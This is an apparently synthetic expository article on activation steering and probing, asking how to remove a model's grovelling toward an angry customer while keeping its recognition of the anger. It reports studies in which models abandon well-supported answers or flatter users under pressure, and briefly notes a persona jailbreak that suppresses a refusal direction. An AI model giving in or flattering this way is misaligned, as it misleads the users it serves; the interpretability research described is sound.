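# Removing a language model's response by steering while keeping its recognition of the trigger

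## Steering, and the difference between noticing a situation and responding to it

Activation steering changes a language model's behaviour by editing the numbers the model computes while it runs, leaving the trained weights and the user's prompt unchanged. It takes far less compute than retraining, and researchers have tried it on behaviours from flattery to refusal. The behaviour someone wants to remove is usually a response to something in the input, so an edit that stops the behaviour may also stop the model from recognising what triggered it.

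Suppose a customer asks a software company's assistant why an app keeps losing work, and the assistant correctly answers that the disk is full. The app crashes again and the customer comes back furious. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) includes a message of this kind among its test prompts: "This is the THIRD time your stupid app has crashed". Suppose the assistant responds by apologising four times, agreeing that its diagnosis must have been wrong, and offering no other. The developer wants to remove the grovelling, but the assistant should still treat the furious message differently from a polite one, because the anger is a sign that the customer needs calming, the fault needs fixing now, and perhaps a human should take over.

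Here the anger is the trigger, and the response is grovelling and dropping the answer. Recognition means that the model represents the trigger internally in a form its later computation can use. It does not imply that the model feels or understands anything. Recognition and response are separable if some intervention can change the response while leaving recognition usable.

Current models do give way like this. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models in conversations with a simulated user who keeps pressing, and scored giving in separately from failing to acknowledge what the user had shared. Under an ordinary system prompt, the models gave in or flattered the user in 26% to 64% of the scenarios built to test for it. The most common fault was abandoning a well-supported position because the user insisted or was upset. A prompt that put accuracy first cut the rate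 for Gemini 3.8 Flash from 64.4% to 7.4%, but raised the same model's failures to acknowledge the user properly from 5.5% to 41.8%. If the paper had scored only giving in, that prompt would have looked like a success. A third prompt, which asked for both firmness and warmth, reduced giving in to 24.9% without raising failures to acknowledge the user above 5.5%, so reducing one does not have to increase the other.

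Strengthening a model's response can also do harm. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) found that training for warmth raised the rate of wrong answers by 7.6 percentage points on the original questions and by 11 points when the user also stated a belief.

These results about prompts and training concern what the models wrote. A model that replies coldly may still have detected the user's distress, and finding out whether it did requires examining the model's internals.

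### Layers, tokens and the residual stream

A language model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers (GPT-3 has 96). Each layer uses the current vectors to compute a result for every token position, then adds that result to the position's vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. What one layer adds remains available to later layers unless one of them deletes it. Components called attention heads carry information from one token's vector to another's. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token, and the process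 repeats for each token of the reply.

In the support case, the capitals and the word "stupid" are at particular token positions in the customer's message. For the anger to affect the reply, some layer has to write information about it into the stream, and attention has to bring that information to the positions where the model is composing its answer. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* that a frustrated customer phrases things differently from a satisfied one, so representing the frustration helps a model learning to predict human text. They found representations of emotion concepts, including anger, in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

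So recognition could happen at one place in the network and the response could form at a later one, which would leave room for an edit in between. Experiments are needed to show whether real models are laid out this way.

### Finding a direction and editing along it

A direction is a unit vector in activation space whose strength in the residual stream tracks some concept or behaviour. The standard way to find one is to collect examples that have the property and examples that lack it, run the model on both sets, record the residual stream at a chosen layer and token position, and subtract one average from the other:

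v = (μ₊ − μ₋) / ‖μ₊ − μ₋‖

μ₊ and μ₋ are the two mean activations, and dividing by the length of their difference makes v a unit vector. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) computed such a difference from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions at every layer and several token positions, then tested the candidates and kept the most effective one. The dot product v·h measures how much of the direction an activation h contains.

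Steering usually means adding a multiple of the direction:

h' = h + αv

A positive α pushes the model towards the behaviour, and a negative α pushes it away. The layers above the edit then compute from the altered vector. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) uses a typical setup. It adds the steering vector at every token position at layer 40, halfway through the network, and repeats the run with α = 0 as a control.

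The size of α matters. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) steers a model that reads both images and text. In that model, the average activations for threatening and neutral scenes are 33 to 59 apart, while the activations themselves have an average length of roughly 244 to 391. A push as long as the activation itself would be about seven times larger than any contrast in the data, and would produce broken text instead of a graded change in behaviour.

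Ablation removes whatever lies along the direction:

h' = h − (v·h)v

Because v has length one, v·h' = v·h − v·h = 0, so nothing along v remains. Ablation removes however much of v each activation contains, whereas addition shifts every activation by the same amount, whether the user is angry or not. Arditi and colleagues add their vector at a single layer but ablate at all layers and positions, which stops later layers from writing the direction back in.

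Both formulas operate exactly on v, but v may not represent what its name suggests. *LocUS* (2026) stresses that a difference of means includes every way in which the two sets of examples differ. Suppose the developer uses the company's chat logs to contrast grovelling replies with composed ones. Nearly all the grovelling replies follow angry messages, and nearly all the composed ones follow polite messages, so the resulting direction contains the anger as well as the grovelling.

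Let a be a unit vector for anger in the input and g an orthogonal unit vector for grovelling, and let the activation be h = 3a + 2g. Ablating g leaves 3a, which is what the developer wants. But suppose the direction from the logs is an even mixture, v = (a + g)/√2. Then v·h = 5/√2, and ablating v gives h' = h − 2.5(a + g) = 0.5a − 0.5g, which removes the grovelling but also five-sixths of the anger component.

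The remedy is to hold the trigger fixed by using angry messages on both sides of the contrast and varying only the replies, so that most of the anger cancels in the subtraction. *VIAS* (Mittal, Anand and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem with workplace values such as integrity and accountability. When the researchers contrasted replies that upheld all the relevant values with replies that violated them, three of the directions were almost identical, with cosine similarities of 0.91 to 0.94, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Using pairs in which one target value changed while the reply still met a minimum standard on the others reduced the similarities to between 0.09 and 0.45 in absolute value. Even then, the researchers could not control each value independently, so careful contrasts reduce the mixing but don't eliminate it.

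### Probes and features

A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, trained to read a concept from activations. A probe for anger would take the residual stream at one layer, compute a weighted sum of its entries, and return "angry" if the sum exceeded some threshold. High accuracy on new messages means that the information is present at that layer in an easily readable form. However, a probe can also score well by memorising individual words, such as swear words. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes the usual safeguard, a control task that gives word types random labels. If the probe learns the random labels about as well as the real ones, its accuracy is weak evidence about the model. A direction can also serve as a probe. Sofroniew and colleagues read emotions by projecting activations onto the same vectors that they use for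 steering.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that approximates an activation as a sum of a few active features from a large learned dictionary: h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, where f is a feature's activation strength and d is the direction it writes. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (Bohacek, Jain and colleagues, 2026) uses an SAE that turns the 4,096 numbers at layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B into 65,536 features, of which about 91 are active on an average input. To ablate a feature, the researchers set its strength to zero, rebuild the activation from the remaining features, and add back the part that the SAE had failed to reconstruct, so that the edit removes only the chosen feature. The features have automatically written labels, which can mislead. For example, one feature that rose along with sycophancy was labelled as relating to list markers in German and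 Russian text.

### Four possible results

In the angry customer example, an intervention has four possible outcomes, because it may or may not remove the model's response to the anger, and the model may or may not still recognize that the customer is angry.

| | Recognition kept | Recognition lost |
|---|---|---|
| **Response gone** | The assistant keeps its correct answer, and can still calm the customer or call a human. | The assistant keeps its correct answer because, for the rest of its computation, the message might as well be polite. |
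| **Response kept** | The assistant grovels as before; the edit missed. | The assistant still grovels, and nothing in its later computation depends on the anger any more. |

A developer who counts apologies cannot tell the two cases in the top row apart. Let A be how strongly the model registers the anger, and suppose that grovelling is G = kA and the tendency to hand over to a human is E = mA. Real models are surely more complicated, but the point still holds. Grovelling falls to zero if the edit either cuts the link between anger and grovelling (k = 0) or stops the model from registering the anger (A = 0). Cutting the link leaves E unchanged, but if A is zero then E is too, and the assistant goes on pleasantly explaining disk space to someone who is about to cancel the contract. Only the other behaviours that depend on A differ between the two cases, so a test of recognition has to measure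 those.

In the bottom row, the edit has destroyed recognition, and another cue now triggers the grovelling. A developer who sees the grovelling persist may wrongly conclude that the edit was too weak and increase α.

Real models can recognize a situation without responding to it, sometimes when the response is wanted. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that one kind of jailbreak, which persuades the model to play a persona, suppresses activity along a direction for refusal but leaves activity along a direction for harmfulness in place.

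Testing a steered model's other abilities is not enough to show that it still recognises the trigger. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) reduces sycophancy with ready-made vectors for roles such as a sceptic or a judge, and the effect is 68% as large as that of a purpose-built vector on one model and 98% as large on another. The sceptic and judge vectors left all 16 target facts in a small test intact, although general capabilities remain untested. This result suggests that the steered model can still answer correctly, but it does not show whether the model still registers what the user believes.

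### Why a readable concept may go unused

Even if an anger probe still detects the anger in the steered model, recognition may not have survived, because a probe can read information that the model's later layers ignore. *ICON decomposition*, a 2026 work on auditing neural networks, cites experiments in which removing a readable property often left the model's predictions unchanged.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, compared the features a truth probe uses with the features that affect the model's answer. They instructed Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to deceive, gave it factual statements to judge true or false, and ranked its SAE features both by how closely they aligned with the probe and by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. The top features in the two rankings overlapped by only about 12%. Ablating features on both lists flipped up to 27% of the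 answers, while ablating the same number of probe-only features flipped 6% and ablating random features flipped 1%. On statements not used for the ranking, the difference was smaller, with 12% flipped for features on both lists and 8.5% for probe-only features, so the probe-only features do have some effect on the answers.

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, found a cleaner separation between recognition and response for toxicity in the small model Gemma-2-2B. Removing the features that fed only the probe cut its toxicity score from 102.5 to 41.3 without changing the model's next token on any prompt. Removing the features that fed only the output changed the next token on every prompt but left the score at 101.8. The separation was weaker for truthfulness, where removing the probe-only features changed a quarter of next tokens. The toxicity result is encouraging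 for editing a response without affecting recognition, but it also shows that a probe's score can fall by more than half without changing the next token. One token is a narrow test, though, and a full reply to an angry customer might depend on information that the next token does not.

Whether a model uses the information a probe can read also depends on the layer. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines image models that count objects. In the last layers, a probe can easily read the count at the positions of the objects and the background, but attention no longer appears to pass it to the position that produces the answer. In the early layers, the object positions drive the answer even though a probe reads the count there poorly, so a failed probe doesn't prove that the information is missing.

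The problem is worse with steering by addition, because the edit h' = h + αv moves every activation at that layer by the same amount. The activations for angry and polite messages stay exactly as far apart as they were, so a probe retrained on the shifted activations can separate them as well as the old probe did before the edit. It would do so even if the edit had made the later layers process both kinds of message the same way.

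## What separable means, and how to test it

A retrained probe can detect anger in activations even when the rest of the network processes them as if the customer were polite, so a successful probe doesn't show that the model can still use that information. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes what a model encodes, what it relies on to produce an output, and what it expresses. In one of its examples, a model that refuses a harmful request must rely on recognising the harm without producing anything harmful. Similarly, the support assistant should still encode the customer's anger and rely on it to decide whether to call a human, but not to decide whether to grovel. Whether an edit can achieve this depends on how the anger and the grovelling connect inside the model.

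### Three arrangements

In a series arrangement, the angry message produces a representation of anger, later layers use that representation to produce a tendency to grovel, and that tendency shapes the reply. Steering against the tendency can stop the grovelling while leaving the representation of anger intact. Editing the representation of anger also stops the grovelling, but it impairs the model's recognition of the anger.

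In a parallel arrangement, the message drives recognition and response by separate routes. Some layers might represent a customer's anger while others link capital letters and exclamation marks directly to excessive apologies, an association learned in training. Cutting the apology route would leave recognition intact, whereas erasing the representation of anger would remove recognition without stopping the apologies.

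In a shared arrangement, the same component of the residual stream represents the customer's anger and directly raises the probability of apologetic words, so any edit that weakens the component affects both. Removing the apology while keeping the recognition requires changing the weights that map this component to the output.

Deliberately erasing recognition helps distinguish these arrangements. If the grovelling survives, it is produced by a separate route. If it stops, the arrangement is series or shared, and the developer can look for an edit in the later layers that stops the grovelling while tasks that depend on recognizing the anger still work. Finding such an edit shows that the response is separable from recognition, but failing to find one is weaker evidence, because the search may have missed it. A real model may also mix all three arrangements differently at different layers.

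The model's recognition of a user's anger will usually drive several responses, some of them good. Suppose this recognition has strength A = 3, grovelling and a calming tone are both proportional to A, and the assistant hands over to a human only when A exceeds 2. Halving A to 1.5 would halve the grovelling, but it would also halve the calming tone and prevent the handover. To remove only the grovelling, the edit has to cut the connection between the recognition and the grovelling while leaving A unchanged.

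Such a connection consists of weights. A later component multiplies the stream h by its own weight vector w and acts on the result, w·h. Steering changes h but not w, so it can cut the connection only indirectly, by removing what the component writes. This works only if the component writes the grovelling along a direction that differs enough from the one carrying the anger.

### How much of the trigger an edit removes

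Let the angry message add a units to the stream along a unit vector d, let r be the unit direction of the response, and let c = d·r be the cosine of the angle between them. Ablating r turns the message's contribution from ad into

ad − (r·ad)r = a(d − cr)

A component that reads along d now gets d·a(d − cr) = a(1 − c²) instead of a. The remaining vector has length a√(1 − c²), and a newly trained probe that points along it can read that full length.

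| Cosine c | Trigger signal left along d | Signal a new probe could use |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99% | 99.5% |
| 0.355 | 87% | 93% |
| 0.6 | 64% | 80% |
| 0.9 | 19% | 44% |

Suppose an angry message has a reading of a = 10 along d, polite messages have a reading of 0, and a neuron in a later layer switches on when the reading passes 5. At c = 0.355, steering removes about 13% of the angry message's reading, leaving 8.7, so the neuron still switches on. At c = 0.9, steering removes 81%, leaving 1.9, so the neuron stays off. A new probe would still find 4.4 units of anger in that message and none in polite ones.

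A ranking test would miss much of this damage. If the activations also contain random noise of equal size in every direction, ablation shrinks the noise along d by a factor of √(1 − c²), so the old direction still ranks angry messages above polite ones exactly as well as the new probe does. But the readings along the old direction are now smaller, so a neuron with a fixed threshold may no longer fire.

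Ablation also sets an activation's component along a direction to zero, rather than to its average. As Dang and Ngo (2026) point out in *Centered Ablation*, removing a direction that overlaps the average activation therefore changes the model's activations on ordinary text.

Subtracting αr shifts every message's reading along d by −αc. Like adding any fixed vector, this preserves the gap between angry and polite messages. With c = 0.9 and α = 8, the angry message's reading falls from 10 to 2.8 and the polite one's falls from 0 to −7.2. Only components that compare the reading with a fixed threshold fail, but the later layers of a trained network contain many of them.

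A ReLU neuron outputs zero below its threshold and the excess above it. Without the subtraction, a neuron with a threshold of 5 would have output 5 for the angry message and 0 for the polite one. After the subtraction, it outputs 0 for both, so no later component can recover the difference from its output. The difference between the two messages is still in the residual stream, where a probe can find it.

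Normalisation can do harm even when c is zero. Most current models rescale the stream to a standard size before each layer reads it, so adding a large vector shrinks everything else in the stream. For example, adding a vector of length 100 at right angles to an activation of length 100 gives a total length of 141, and rescaling back to 100 makes every other reading 29% smaller.

A language model also reads its own output, so once the edit has made the assistant's first sentence calm, that sentence becomes part of the input for the next. Calm replies probably follow polite messages more often than furious ones, so the model's recognition of the customer's anger could fade over the course of a reply even if the edit doesn't affect it directly. But the customer's message stays in the context, and attention can pick up the anger from it again. To separate the edit's direct effect from the effect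 of the calm text, a developer can give the unedited model the same calm sentences as if it had written them, and compare its probe readings with the edited model's.

### Reading a concept and changing it

The calculation so far assumes that later components read the anger along d, the direction that represents it, but their weights can point in a quite different direction. A component with weights w gets a(w·d) from the anger, and subtracting αr shifts its reading by −α(w·r). If w is at right angles to r, neither subtraction nor ablation changes the reading, even when c is 0.9. The damage therefore depends on the angle between r and w.

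The classic treatment of this difference is a brain imaging paper, *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013). It calls the weights that extract a signal a filter, and the direction in which the signal appears in the data a pattern. In its simplest example, one channel records a signal plus a distractor such as a heartbeat, x₁ = s + n, and a second channel records only the distractor, x₂ = n. The pattern is (1, 0), because the signal appears only in the first channel. The best filter is (1, −1), because x₁ − x₂ = s. It gives the two channels weights of equal size, although the second contains no signal.

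Ablating the filter direction does not remove s. It turns (s + n, n) into (n + s/2, n + s/2), so the filter's output is zero, but each channel now contains half the signal, including the one that had none before. Ablating the pattern removes the signal, leaving (0, n).

Haufe and colleagues contrast a surgeon, who must know where a brain function originates before cutting, with a brain-computer interface, which only has to decode the function accurately. Monitoring a model is like the interface's task, while steering it is closer to the surgeon's.

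Their second example has two classes centred at (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), with noise that is negatively correlated across the channels. The first channel alone correlates with the class at 0.83 and the second at only 0.04, yet the best filter is proportional to (1, 2) and raises the correlation to 0.92. It puts twice the weight on the uninformative channel because that channel helps to cancel the noise. Multiplying the filter by the covariance matrix Σ of the data recovers the pattern:

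p ∝ Σw

Here that gives (1, 0) again. A step of one unit along the filter moves the data only 0.45 units along the pattern and 0.89 units along the channel unrelated to the class.

The same thing happens in language models. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, built a continuous range of directions from a noise-cancelling filter to the difference of means, and tested each as both a probe and a steering vector in three models. To keep the comparison fair, they chose steering strengths that changed the models' next-token predictions on neutral sentences by the same amount. They measured probing by AUROC, the chance that a random example with the concept scores above a random example without it, where guessing gives 0.5.

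For both truthfulness and sentiment, the best probe was never the best steering direction. The best probes reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference of means. But when used to steer truthfulness, the best probe had 21% to 64% of the effect of the difference of means. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the difference of means. An intermediate direction steered better than either, but that advantage disappeared in two of the three models when the researchers used the same texts for probing and steering.

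Probe weights also depend more on the training sample. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained each probe five times on different subsets of questions. The least similar pair of weight vectors had a median cosine of 0.82 in one model and 0.84 in another, compared with 0.99 for both the patterns and the mean differences. *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) reports that directions that detect a concept can still often steer it, but gives an example where the steering direction can't be worked out from the detection direction. Turning a filter into a pattern requires the covariance of the activations, which the filter alone doesn't contain.

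We can look up the reading weights at the last step of a language model, because they are the vectors γ that the model stores for each word in its vocabulary. The model represents the context as a final vector λ, and the probability of a word is proportional to exp(λ·γ). *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) uses this to define two directions for each concept. The measurement direction γ̄ is the direction shared by the differences between the vectors of word pairs such as "king" and "queen". Adding the intervention direction λ̄ to the context vector changes that concept and no other.

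Their definition of "no other" covers concepts that can vary freely, which they call causally separable. English or French and male or female are causally separable, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" fill all four combinations. For a concept W and any causally separable concept Z, the intervention direction must satisfy

λ̄_W·γ̄_W > 0 and λ̄_W·γ̄_Z = 0

A vector that changes W leaves Z unchanged only if it is at right angles to the direction that measures Z. Its angle to the vector that changes Z doesn't matter. For example, if W is measured along (1, 0) and Z along (1, 1), adding (1, 0) raises both readings by one, but adding (1, −1) raises W by one and leaves Z unchanged.

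Ordinary angles are an unreliable guide here because training doesn't fix them. Multiplying every word vector by an invertible matrix and every context vector by its inverse transpose leaves all the model's predictions unchanged, but it changes the angles between concepts. Park and colleagues therefore replace the ordinary dot product with a causal inner product, under which causally separable concepts are at right angles. They estimate it from the covariance of the word vectors over the whole vocabulary:

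⟨γ, γ′⟩ = γᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ γ′

The same matrix converts a measurement direction γ̄ into an intervention direction λ̄ = Cov(γ)⁻¹γ̄. Cov(γ) is a covariance over words, not activations, so this formula is not the inverse of the filter-to-pattern conversion.

In LLaMA-2 7B, 26 of the 27 concepts they tested had a recognisable direction, and most causally separable pairs were nearly at right angles. Adding the male-to-female direction after "Long live the" made "queen" more likely relative to "king" without making "King" more likely relative to "king". The right angles are weaker evidence than they look, because *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* reports that the orthogonality found in this line of work appears practically everywhere, including where it shouldn't. The theory also covers only the final vectors, while most steering happens in the middle layers, where nobody can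 directly look up the reading weights.

Anger in a message and grovelling in the reply are separable in everyday life, since a person can write a composed answer to a furious customer or a grovelling one to a polite customer. It is therefore conceivable that an edit could remove a model's grovelling while keeping its recognition of anger. A small cosine between two steering directions doesn't show that a developer has found such an edit, and Ong and colleagues found that these cosines predict side effects poorly.

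### Erasing recognition on purpose

Deliberately removing the model's recognition of the trigger shows what depends on it, and provides a known case of lost recognition to compare with a steering edit. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) introduced the standard linear method, least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), which prevents every linear classifier from detecting a concept at a layer while changing the activations as little as possible.

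The method rests on a proof that linear classifiers can do no better than a constant guess if and only if all classes have the same average activation. Equal averages are enough because a linear classifier's average score on angry messages equals its score at the average angry activation. If angry and polite messages have the same average activation, they therefore get the same average score. For the usual convex measures of error, scores that vary around a shared average do no better than giving every message that average score.

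LEACE makes the averages coincide in three steps. It rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, projects out whatever correlates with the concept, and undoes the rescaling. For a concept with two values, as *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes, the projection removes at most one direction, and the whole operation simplifies to

x′ = x − p (f·(x − μ)) / (f·p)

where μ is the overall average, p is the difference of means and f = Σ⁻¹p is the corresponding filter. In other words, LEACE measures the concept with the filter and removes it along the pattern.

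In the two-class example from brain imaging, p = (1, 0) and f = (1, 2), so LEACE turns (x₁, x₂) into (−2x₂, x₂), whereas ordinary ablation of p gives (0, x₂). Both make the two class averages equal. LEACE keeps the part of x₁ that can be predicted from x₂, so its average squared change is smaller, at 2.67 instead of 3.27.

Ordinary ablation of a mean difference is therefore a rougher form of linear erasure. For example, a developer might subtract the average activation on polite messages from the average on angry ones, then ablate the resulting direction to stop the model from grovelling. This removes the model's linear recognition of anger at that layer, no matter how good the replies look.

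Belrose and colleagues used LEACE to remove information about parts of speech at every layer of several language models, fitting each layer's edit after applying the edits to earlier layers. In LLaMA 7B, this raised the prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. Erasing a random subspace of the same size left the error at 0.69, so the model was relying on part-of-speech information. A cruder eraser, which ignores correlations between features, raised the error to 3.24 and would have exaggerated that reliance. In BERT, erasing parts of speech did the most damage at layer 11, although probes detected them best in earlier layers.

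The guarantee about linear classifiers concerns average error, but *Erasing the Wrong Thing* points out that a linear score can still be informative under AUROC. Suppose polite messages always score 0, while nine in ten angry messages score 1 and the tenth scores −9. Both groups average zero, yet an angry message outscores a polite one 90% of the time.

The larger loophole is that information can survive in a nonlinear form that linear probes miss. Fel and colleagues trained an image model to classify birds while LEACE erased the background, land or water, at layer 9. At that layer, the original background direction had an AUROC of 0.44 and a retrained linear probe 0.59, but a nonlinear probe scored above 0.98. Linear probes worked again within two layers. The average activations for land and water matched after the erasure, but the activations still spread differently around those averages,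 and the next layers turned that difference back into a difference in averages. Training strengthens this kind of encoding, so a model with frozen weights may recover less. Even so, a failed linear probe at the edited layer doesn't prove that the model has lost recognition.

### Cause and isolation

An edit for the support assistant has to change one thing and leave others alone. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces a benchmark that scores these two requirements separately, using facts about cities, people, verbs, objects and occupations. To test whether a feature carries a city's continent, the researchers run Llama2-7B on "Paris is in the continent of" and replace the feature's value with the value it takes in "Tokyo is a large city". If the feature carries the continent, the model should answer "Asia". They then make the same replacement in "People in Paris speak", where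 the answer should still be "French".

The cause score is the fraction of prompts about the target attribute on which the answer changes to the donor's value. The isolation score is the fraction of prompts about other attributes on which the answer stays the same. RAVEL's overall score is their average:

Disentangle = ½(Cause + Iso)

The average of the cause and isolation scores is easy to misread, because an edit that does nothing gets 50% (0 for cause, 1 for isolation), and an edit that replaces everything could get the same (1 for cause, 0 for isolation). On entities held out of training, replacing the whole representation scored 40.5%, sparse autoencoder features 48.6%, and the best method 60.1%. The best method learned its subspace from examples that trained it both to change the target attribute and to preserve the others.

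The researchers could isolate language from continent, but not country from language or latitude from longitude. All five methods that learned from labelled examples failed on the same two pairs. For the country feature, isolation rose from 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16, so an edit that fails at an early layer may work at a later one, where the model has separated the attributes further.

For the angry customer, the cause score would be how often the model stops grovelling when its response feature is replaced with the value from a composed reply. The isolation score would be how often the same change leaves handovers and answers about the customer's mood unchanged. Using values from real runs also avoids pushing the model into states that no input would produce, which is a risk with a large α.

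### A test battery

A developer can test a steering edit by running matched angry and polite messages through the model with and without the edit. The table lists the results to expect if the edit cuts only the link between recognition and response, if it erases recognition, and if it damages the model generally.

| Test | Only the link cut | Recognition erased | General damage |
|---|---|---|---|
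| Rate of grovelling | Falls | Falls, unless it has its own route | May fall |
| "Is this customer angry?" | Correct | Near guessing | Unreliable |
| Choosing which ticket needs a human first | Unchanged | Worse | Worse |
| Anger probe downstream, original and retrained | Both work | Both fail | Varies |
| Calming tone and handovers | Kept | Lost | Worse |
| Unrelated questions | Unchanged | Unchanged | Worse |
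| Random direction of equal size | No such effects | No such effects | Similar damage |

The direct question is easy to ask, but its answer is also an output, so steering might change it by making the model say "no" more often. Asking both "is the customer angry?" and "is the customer calm?" guards against that, and the reply inversion test uses a related method for harmful requests. Even a correct answer is limited evidence, because the question directs the model to look for anger that it might otherwise ignore. The battery therefore also needs the ticket task, which depends on the anger without mentioning it.

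The probes belong at a later layer than the edit, after the layers in between have processed it. Ong and colleagues read their behaviours four to five layers later. If the original probe fails and a retrained one works, the information has moved or shifted, and only the behavioural tests can show whether the model still uses it. If both fail, Fel and colleagues suggest trying a nonlinear probe, then a different layer, and as a last resort a separate model that reads the text. That model can detect that the customer is angry, but not whether the edited model has recognised it.

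Steering can remove good responses to the anger without anyone noticing if the test messages never call for them. Ong and colleagues use six sets of prompts, from coding problems to emotional support, because a side effect is visible only where the affected behaviour could appear. A test of the support assistant would need some angry customers who should get a human and some who only need the disk cleared. Otherwise, we couldn't tell whether the assistant judges each handover well or does the same thing every time.

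Steering along random directions measures how much of an effect comes from disturbing the model at all. In Ong and colleagues' experiments, random directions moved scores by about 0.007 on a four-point scale, but their effect can be larger. When Sadeghi and Becker steered three models towards saying that they didn't know an answer, abstentions on uncertain wrong answers rose by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points. Random directions with the same side effect on neutral text raised them by 7, 9 and 1 points.

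Ablating a random direction does not control for overlap between the grovelling direction and the anger direction. In a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions, a random direction's cosine with the anger direction is typically only about 1/√4096, or 0.016, so ablating it would leave the representation of anger almost unchanged. If the anger probe fails under the steering edit but still works under a random one, the developer knows that the choice of direction matters. The developer still has to find out whether the grovelling direction overlaps with anger because of how the model works or because of how the examples were chosen.

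## How a model represents a user's anger and its own reply

The most direct measurement of such an overlap comes from Sofroniew and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, who studied its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. They extracted one set of directions for the emotions of whoever is speaking and another for the emotions of the other person in the conversation. For each emotion, the two directions are almost at right angles, so a developer might be able to edit a reply without erasing the model's representation of the anger that prompted it. But when the researchers added the direction for an angry conversation partner to the model's activations on a plain greeting, the model apologised.

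### Emotion vectors from stories

The researchers listed 171 emotion words, from "afraid" to "worthless", and had the model write short stories about characters who felt each emotion. The model wrote 12 stories on each of 100 topics for every emotion, or 205,200 in total. The prompt banned the emotion word and its direct synonyms, so the stories conveyed anger through actions such as smashing a coffee mug or gripping a computer mouse until it creaked.

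They then ran the stories through the model and averaged the residual stream over each story from its 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent. The vector for an emotion e is the average over its own stories minus the average over all the emotions:

v_e = μ_e − (1/171) Σ μ_k

The researchers used the same 100 topics for every emotion, so the topics mostly cancel in the subtraction. To remove other unwanted influences, they recorded activations on emotionally neutral dialogues, found the main directions along which these activations varied, and projected those directions out of the emotion vectors. Most of the results come from one layer about two-thirds of the way through the model.

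A story about a furious neighbour contains both the reasons for the anger and the signs of it, so a vector built from such stories doesn't separate recognising anger from expressing it. These vectors respond to more than emotional vocabulary. In one test, a user says they feel great after taking Tylenol and asks for help getting more. Changing only the dose, from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, raised the reading for "terrified" in the later layers, although the user is equally cheerful in both versions. A reading on the user's tokens can therefore reflect the danger of the situation rather than the user's mood.

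### The end of the message and the start of the reply

People usually answer sadness with sympathy and excitement with enthusiasm, so in most conversations the user's emotion and the reply's are hard to tell apart. The researchers wrote eight prompts in which these emotions should differ, including a complaint that the assistant's last response was useless. They measured the activation of emotion vectors at the punctuation near the end of the user's message and again at the colon after "Assistant", the last token before the reply. The correlation between the two measurements was only 0.11. Activation of the "loving" vector rose substantially at the colon in all eight cases, whatever emotion the user had expressed.

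The researchers then let the model write 20 tokens of each reply and averaged the readings over those tokens. The readings at the colon had a correlation of 0.87 with these averages, compared with 0.59 for the readings at the user's punctuation. So the model already represents much of the reply's emotional tone at the colon, before writing the reply.

Eight prompts is a small sample, and the three correlations are hard to reconcile. If they all came from the same readings, the two positions together would predict the reply's emotion almost perfectly, so the 0.11 probably comes from a different selection of readings. The general pattern is still useful for steering. Tokens in these models can't attend to later tokens, so an edit that starts at the colon can't change anything the model has computed on the customer's words. Whatever the model represented there remains available, provided the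 edited positions can still use it.

The emotion vectors track whichever emotion matters for the text coming next, rather than a lasting mood. In 16 prompts that gave two people different emotions, the vector for a person's emotion rose again in the later layers when the text referred back to that person. The researchers also trained a classifier to find a signal that marks a speaker's emotion at every token. It did well on dialogues like those in its training set, but on ordinary documents it responded most strongly to passages with little emotional content.

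If the model retrieves the customer's anger only when it becomes relevant, a low anger reading while the assistant explains how to free up disk space doesn't mean the model has lost that information. The probe should read the tokens where the anger ought to affect what comes next, such as the start of the reply or the decision to call a human.

### The present speaker and the other speaker

To separate the two speakers properly, the researchers had a model write dialogues between a person and an AI assistant, with an emotion chosen at random for each. An excited person might be talking to a melancholy assistant. They averaged the activations over either the human's turns or the assistant's turns, and grouped the dialogues by either the human's emotion or the assistant's. This gives four vectors for each emotion:

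| | Read on the human's turns | Read on the assistant's turns |
|---|---|---|
| **The human's emotion** | Present speaker | Other speaker |
| **The assistant's emotion** | Other speaker | Present speaker |

For each emotion, the two present-speaker vectors are very similar to each other, and so are the two other-speaker vectors, but the present-speaker vectors are nearly orthogonal to the other-speaker ones. The emotions are arranged in much the same way in both sets, with similar emotions close together, so the model seems to represent the same emotional structure twice, along different directions. The vectors from the stories resemble the present-speaker set.

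Neither set is specific to the user or the assistant. The researchers got much the same vectors when they repeated the experiment with "Person 1" and "Person 2" in place of "Human" and "Assistant", although they can't rule out assistant-specific representations that their method missed.

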